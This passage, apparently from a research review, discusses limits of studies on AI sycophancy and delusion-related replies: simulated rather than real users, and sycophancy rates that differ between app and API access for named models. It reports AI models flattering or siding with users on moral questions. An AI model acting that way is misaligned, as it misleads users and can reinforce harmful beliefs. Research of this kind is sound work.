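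The results for AISI's questions, *SWAY*'s opposite assumptions, Mohsin and colleagues' rewards and the Gemini instruction all describe assistants' replies, not users' beliefs. The warned users and the network of friends were simulated. Earlier tests of delusion-related behaviour, including one that compared several interventions, also didn't use data from real users, according to *DelusionEval* (2026). Simulated users can be realistic in some respects. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology checked simulated messages for distress and delusional content. But they read each message in isolation, so their check doesn't establish that simulated users change their minds over a conversation as real users would.

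A remedy that works in researchers' tests may work differently in the product, because researchers usually reach models through an API, while most people use an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two on a measure of moral sycophancy. ChatGPT-5.3 scored about 45% in the app and 20% through the API, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 38% and 22%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored lower in the app, at 43%, than through the API, at 82%. These differences are as large as many of the improvements reported for remedies.
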